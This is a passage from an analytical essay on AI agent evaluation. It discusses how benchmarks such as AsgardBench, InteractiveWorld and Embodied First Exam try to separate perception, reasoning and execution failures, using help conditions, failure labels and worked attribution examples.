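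This is better evidence of a separate weakness in reasoning than a low correlation would be, because it excludes the cases in which the model misread the board. It doesn't show an execution failure, though, because a model that chooses an illegal move has made its mistake before acting.

*Seeing Without Understanding* reports that when pieces were misread, neighbouring ones tended to shift in the same direction, as if a whole region of the image had moved. The same number of errors leaves more boards free of mistakes when the errors cluster on a few boards than when they are scattered. Two models that each read 90 percent of the squares correctly could therefore differ greatly in how often they read a whole board correctly, which is another reason the score may not track success.

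### What a fixed version of a live task would leave out

Testing models on the same tasks both live and as fixed images would avoid some of these difficulties, because the tasks would no longer differ. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 120 live tasks that help to show what such a comparison could and couldn't establish. The tested model is an assistant that sees through a wearable camera, and a second model plays the wearer in a simulated building. The assistant gives advice in ordinary language, the simulated wearer acts on it, and a program checks whether everything ends up in the required state.

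The assistant never moves anything itself, so trouble with a mouse or coordinates couldn't explain a gap between live and fixed versions of these tasks. Even so, Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the 12 models that Wang and colleagues tested, completed only 41.7 percent of the live tasks. It solved 85 percent of the tasks that called for a decision, such as choosing the cheaper of two suppliers, and 20 percent of those that required step-by-step guidance.

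If an evaluator turned live tasks into fixed image sequences, the most informative tasks would be those that a model solved in only one form. Equal average scores can hide many of these. For example, a model might solve 60 tasks in each form but only 45 in both, leaving 15 solved only live and 15 solved only from fixed images. The first group would show that a model can fail a static question and still succeed at the live task. The second would contain the live failures that an evaluator might be tempted to blame on acting.

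Some mismatches would occur by chance, because a model doesn't always behave the same way twice. If a model solves a given task half the time, two live runs would give different results half the time. The evaluator would therefore need to run each form repeatedly to tell how many mismatches came from the change of form.

Even a consistent failure on the live version wouldn't show that action was the problem, because a fixed sequence of images removes the need to decide where to look as well as the need to act. In one task, the user can't find two squeegees stored in a lidded box inside a cabinet in another room. The live assistant has to guide the user to the right place, and it sees the contents of the cabinet only if the user opens it. If the images in a static version include the open cabinet, the hardest part of the search has already been done.

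A model answering a static question also doesn't have to decide when to speak, while the live assistant has to decide after each action whether to give advice, stay silent or end the task. In another example, a user is about to leave home after the fridge and a window were left open earlier. A question such as "What should the user do before leaving?" shows that something needs attention, but the live assistant has to remember the problem and raise it unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70 percent of the decision tasks but only 15 percent of those that required a timely warning.

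A correct answer to a static question may also be too vague for the simulated person to follow, especially in the tasks where that person is blind and receives no images. The simulated person can also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the person completed every task with an ideal assistant and none without help, but this doesn't show how well the person copes with advice that is correct but unclear.

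Finally, bad advice changes what the live assistant sees next. If it sends the user to the wrong room, it has to recognise the mistake from a view that would never appear in a recording of a successful search. A static sequence shows the same images whatever the model answers, so it can't test whether the model would recover.

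## Locating the failure by giving help or reading the record

Average scores across models can't show why a particular run failed, so some evaluators go back to the failed runs. One method is to give the agent something it may have lacked, such as a text description of the screen, and run the task again. The Scratch study, for example, gave agents the correct starting points for drags. Another method is to read the recorded run and label where it went wrong.

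### Why shares of blame don't add up

Suppose an agent reads the screen correctly in 60 percent of tasks and would carry out the right actions in 30 percent, and that the two are independent. Out of 100 tasks, the results would be:

| | Execution would succeed | Execution would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reading succeeds | 18 | 42 |
| Reading fails | 12 | 28 |

The agent completes 18 tasks and fails 82. With perfect reading, it would also complete the 12 tasks in which only reading failed, raising success to 30 percent. With perfect execution, it would instead complete 42 more tasks, raising success to 60 percent. Together these gains account for 54 of the failures. In the remaining 28, both reading and execution would fail, so neither kind of help is enough alone.

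The value of each repair depends on which comes first. Fixing reading first adds 12 points, and fixing execution then adds 70. In the opposite order, execution adds 42 points and reading adds 40. Averaging the two orders gives reading 26 points and execution 56, which do add up to 82. But averaging is only one way to divide the 28 tasks between the two repairs, and other ways would fit the results equally well.

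Labels have the same problem, because three labellers could describe every run accurately and still count the causes of the same 82 failures differently. One who records the earliest error in each run would attribute 40 failures to reading and 42 to execution. One who records the last error would attribute 12 to reading and 70 to execution. One who records every error would list 110 causes.

To measure how two kinds of help interact, an evaluator needs four sets of runs: one without help, one with each kind alone, and one with both.

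### Household tasks with easy controls

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) makes execution easy for every agent. Its 108 tasks take place in simulated kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. The agent gives commands such as "FIND Mug" or "PICKUP Mug", and the software handles the walking and gripping. The agent still has to notice what the task requires. In a coffee task, for example, it may find that the mug is dirty, and then that other things have to come out of the sink before it can wash the mug.

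After each command, the agent normally sees the scene before and after, and learns whether the command succeeded. The researchers also ran versions without images, without the success reports, or with explanations of each failure, such as that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it. These are the success rates of three models:

| Model | Images, success reports | Images, no feedback | Images, explanations | No images, success reports | No images, explanations |
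|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 55.2% | 66.4% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 21.3% | 41.2% | 4.2% | 8.6% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 76.5 percent of the tasks with images and 36.1 percent without, so it clearly got useful information from the images. The drop doesn't show how many of its failures with images came from misreading them. Measuring that would require telling the agent the true state in text, such as "the mug is dirty", and the benchmark has no such condition.

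The explanations come closest, but the model gets them only after a mistake, and they include the rules of the simulator as well as the state of the scene. Their value also depends on whether the model has images. They added 17.8 points for GPT-4o with images and 4.4 without, but only 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL with images and 24.4 without. Kimi's score with images fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance, although Tupini and colleagues write that explanations helped every model.

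A smaller aid gives clearer evidence that models misread the image. In this simulator, a held object floats at the bottom of the image, where it can look as if it is lying on a counter, so the researchers drew a translucent hand over it. Without the hand, success fell from 30.6 to 15.7 percent for GLM-4.6V and from 68.8 to 61.4 percent for Kimi, even though the instructions explained that held objects would float. The hand doesn't help a model carry out commands, so the extra failures probably began when a model misjudged whether it was holding something.

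Extra visual information doesn't help every model, though. In the reported results, GPT-4o and GLM-4.6V performed worse without the image from before the last action, but Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 72.5 to 78.7 percent.

### Describing a maze in words

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) includes a condition in which the agent receives the environment's state in words. Its agents move through mazes seen from above, using six commands to turn, move, pick up or toggle objects, and declare that they have finished. Keys open doors and switches open gates, but the standard instructions don't explain this. The researchers can add or remove each mechanism without changing the graphics, the commands or the scoring.

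In a preliminary test, three models attempted 15 mazes under 12 conditions, which gave 45 attempts per condition. Five of the conditions were:

| Condition | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Image and text description of the current state | 27 of 45 |
| Image alone | 5 of 45 |
| Image and text, with every mechanism explained | 25 of 45 |
| Image and text, with extended reasoning | 30 of 45 |
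| Image and text, with the whole route planned at once | 11 of 45 |

The text description added 22 successes, far more than extended reasoning did. This is strong evidence that the models couldn't get what they needed from the picture alone. But written positions are also easier to reason with, so even a model that saw every wall correctly might plan better from text. To check this, an evaluator could have the model describe the maze from the image and then give it back its own description. If the model did as well as with the true description, its problem would be in using what it saw.

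The main evaluation used 50 other mazes and the image alone. A search program calculated the shortest solution from any position, counting every turn and toggle, so the researchers could also score unfinished attempts:

progress = 1 − (actions still needed at the end / actions needed at the start)

An agent that starts 40 actions from the goal and stops 30 actions away gets a progress score of 0.25. Picking up the right key raises the score, but standing next to the goal may add nothing if the agent is on the wrong side of a locked door.

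GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without a switch, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved seven. No model solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch and gate. Among mazes of similar length, a switch and gate lowered GPT-6 Astra's progress by 0.57.

The record of commands shows how GPT-6 Astra failed. To open a gate, the agent has to stand on the switch and toggle it. GPT-6 Astra tried to pick switches up 63 times and toggled gates as if they were doors, but it never toggled a switch while standing on it. It evidently saw that there was something to interact with and sent the commands it had chosen. The researchers conclude that it failed to discover what the switch does, which is neither a misreading nor an execution failure.

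If that is right, explaining the switch should help, but explaining every mechanism didn't help in the preliminary test. That test used different models and mazes and supplied the state in text, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The study doesn't include a direct test, which would rerun the 35 unsolved mazes after giving GPT-6 Astra the image and one sentence about switches.

Someone who reads only the record can also reach the wrong explanation. In this maze, an agent must stand on a key to pick it up, but Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pick up keys from a neighbouring cell 570 times and while standing on one only seven times. The model had probably learned the normal rule in MiniGrid, the software on which the researchers built their mazes, where agents pick up objects from the next cell. Someone reading the log without knowing that rule might conclude that the model misjudged its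 position by one cell.

### Rerunning a robot's failures

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses both help and labels to study agents that control simulated robots. In the standard setting, an agent has only sensor readings, such as camera and depth images, and usually can't start again after a mistake. In the privileged setting, it can read the exact state of the simulation and practise without limit before submitting its solution. On 391 difficult tasks available in both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 30 percent in the standard setting and 77 percent in the privileged one.

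To find out why, the researchers added two kinds of help to the standard setting, separately and together. One was a query that returned the position, size and speed of every object. The other was unlimited resets, with the option of saving a moment and returning to it. They also sorted GPT-6 Astra's original failures by the stage at which they occurred. A precise stage needs something like a tight fit, an exact path or contact with a moving object, while a coarse stage may only require putting an object into a container. In the table, the last two columns give the share of those original failures that each new run solved:

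| Help given | All 391 tasks solved | 91 precise failures solved | 97 coarse failures solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | 28% | – | – |
| None, and no report of success | 31% | 19% | 14% |
| Exact object state | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Unlimited resets | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Exact state and resets | 68% | 47% | 67% |

The run with no report of success gave the agent no help and only hid the signal that it had finished. It therefore serves as a rough second attempt, in which the agent solved 14 to 19 percent of its earlier failures. With exact information, the agent solved 21 percent of the 91 precise failures, only about two more than in the second attempt. Without this comparison, an evaluator might credit the information for the full 21 percent.

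At precise stages, the exact state was much more useful when combined with resets, and the two together solved about ten more failures than resets alone. Knowing where everything was helped little until the agent could also practise, much as perfect reading can't fix a task where execution would also fail. This is hard to see in the totals for all tasks, where the gains look almost independent. The exact state added 17 points, resets added 25, and the two together added 40.

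Giving the agent resets helped more than giving it the exact state, but this doesn't show that execution is the larger problem, because resets also make up for poor perception. An agent that misjudges the position of a peg can try, miss and correct its estimate. Giving the exact state also does more than correct misreadings, because it provides positions more accurately than even a careful reader could judge from the cameras.

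### What the robot labels could and couldn't show

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of the stage labels, which cover eight agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rest and then reviewed them all. People had checked earlier versions and used the errors they found as examples in the final prompts. Because the reviewer saw the existing labels, the review doesn't measure how often two independent labellers would agree. Wang and colleagues also warn that the two models left the cause of a failure blank at different rates.

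Perception is labeled as a cause in only 4 percent of the failures in the standard setting. Yet giving GPT-6 Astra the exact state raised its success rate by 17 points, equivalent to nearly a quarter of its failures. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 4 percent covers all eight agents and some of the 17 points may be due to chance. Still, the labels probably miss many failures in which the agent had a poor estimate of where something was.

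Wang and colleagues explain that the labellers worked from video and logs without the simulator's exact state, so they often couldn't distinguish a wrong estimate from a wrong movement. For 47 percent of the failures, they couldn't name a cause more specific than "control". Perception errors were easier to recognise when the agent acted on the wrong object. For example, while packing a lunch box, Gemini 4 Argon pulled open a dark cabinet that it had mistaken for the fridge.

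The labels are more informative about where attempts failed. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same standard task, they failed at the same stage 56 percent of the time on average, compared with the 31 percent expected by chance. But agents that fail at the same stage may fail for different reasons. In one task, a robot had to catch a ball in a cup, pour it out and catch it again. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch and failed at the second. Four hit an obstacle with the cup, two never got the ball out, and one held the cup too high.

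### Labelling failures on a computer screen

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, studied an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. A model read the records of the agent's failures and gave each failure one or more of four labels. A cognitive failure means that the agent misunderstood the goal or the next step, and a visual state misunderstanding means that it misread the screen. Hidden operation blindness means that it didn't find a command that wasn't visible on the screen, such as one inside a menu. A grounding error means that it chose the right target but missed it.

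The researchers report a different dominant failure on each of three benchmarks: hidden operations on OSWorld (67.1 percent), grounding errors on WebForge (70.0 percent), and misread screens on AgentNetBench (45.1 percent). But on OSWorld, cognitive failures (82.6 percent) and misread screens (73.1 percent) were both more common than hidden operations.

The AgentNetBench figure is also a rate per action, while the others are rates per task. Because misreadings add up over a long task, 45.1 percent per action could be a far worse problem than 73.1 percent per task.

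Under the labelling instructions, each percentage is a share of all tasks, including completed ones. The agent completed 18.3 percent of the OSWorld tasks, so if the published figures follow this rule, nearly every failed task was labelled a cognitive failure, and the label does little to distinguish one failure from another.

Choi and colleagues then gave the agent examples from earlier successful runs, in several forms. The full version of their system, AGMem, uses cropped screenshots, chooses examples that match the current subtask, and supplies others that show how to recover from errors. The results on OSWorld were:

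| Examples given | Tasks completed | Tasks with a misread screen | Tasks with a grounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 73.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 69.6% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 68.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 32.3% | 22.5% |

The share of tasks with a misread screen was 36 points lower with AGMem than with cropped screenshots, but the success rate was only 1.4 points higher, or about four of the 316 tasks. If the misreadings had been the only obstacle in those tasks, many more should have succeeded. Either most of the runs had another fatal problem, or the label is a poor measure of misreading. Choi and colleagues report no comparison with human labels that could help decide between these explanations.

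*OSWorld 2.0* describes failures that are hard to classify as either reading or execution. Its agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during a task, guessed instead of asking the user, skipped checks, and struggled to work out hidden states. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort detecting and repairing their own errors. The researchers conclude that basic control of the interface was not the main problem.

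In one of these tasks, an email that changes the situation arrives while the agent is filing an expense claim. If the agent never returns to the inbox, none of its screenshots shows the email, so it has missed the information without misreading anything. If it opens the email and still files the claim as before, it may have misread the message, forgotten it or decided it was irrelevant. The screenshots and the claim would be the same in all three cases.

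### When reasoning and action disagree

Some agents write out their reasoning before each action, which gives a labeller more evidence. This reasoning can reveal a misreading directly. In one AsgardBench task, GPT-4o mistook a reflection for flames and wrote that a pan was on fire.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, compared the reasoning and actions of three phone agents. At each step, they checked whether the action was correct and whether the reasoning implied the correct action:

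| | Correct action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning implies the correct action | Both right | Execution gap |
| Reasoning implies a wrong action | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

The study found that execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps. Larger models had fewer mismatches overall, but even the largest had a sizable execution gap.

An agent's reasoning can be correct even when it has misread the screen, so an execution gap isn't necessarily an execution failure. An agent may write "tap the confirm button" and then tap Cancel because it mistook one button for the other. The written step is right, but it doesn't show which button the agent had in mind. The study also counts an action as wrong unless it matches the recording, so some execution gaps may be valid alternative steps.

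The researchers used AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the three agents they were testing, to determine which action the reasoning implied. It received the screenshot and any action history along with the reasoning, because a phrase like "the button below" is ambiguous without them. But if the reasoning is vague, the evaluator may identify the right button from this extra context. The agent's reasoning would then be counted as correct, which would make the execution gap look larger than it is.

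Dong and colleagues checked the evaluator against human judgements on a sample of 1,800 steps. Two people labelled each step independently, and the researchers kept only the steps where both gave the same definite answer. This made the labels more reliable but removed the ambiguous cases, where the evaluator was most likely to go wrong. Its accuracy on the remaining steps therefore probably overstates its accuracy on the full data.

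If an agent shows a reasoning gap, taking the correct action after reasoning towards a different one, it must have relied on something besides what it wrote. Written reasoning is therefore useful but incomplete evidence of how an agent uses perception while acting.

### Using labels to choose what to test

Labels can narrow down which kind of help to try. Suppose an agent clicks just below the country list in an address form and opens the wrong field. The screenshot and the click are the same whether it misjudged where the list was or saw the list correctly but produced the wrong coordinate. An evaluator could restart the form from the same point and supply the list's exact position. If the agent succeeded much more often than in repeated runs without help, it probably had trouble locating the list. If it still missed, the evaluator could let it select the list by name and have the software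 do the clicking.

How the help is given can also affect the result. Telling the agent "the country field shows Austria" gives it the correct value, but also directs its attention to that field. A full description of the form would leave the agent to decide what was relevant. The state query in Embodied First Exam is closer to a full description, since the agent has to call it and the researchers removed goal markers and hints from what it returned.

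To rerun a task, an evaluator must be able to return the software to the same state, which is often impossible outside a test environment. If an agent has sent a real payment to the wrong person, for example, the evaluator can't repeat the transaction to see whether a text description would have prevented the mistake, so the record may be the only evidence.
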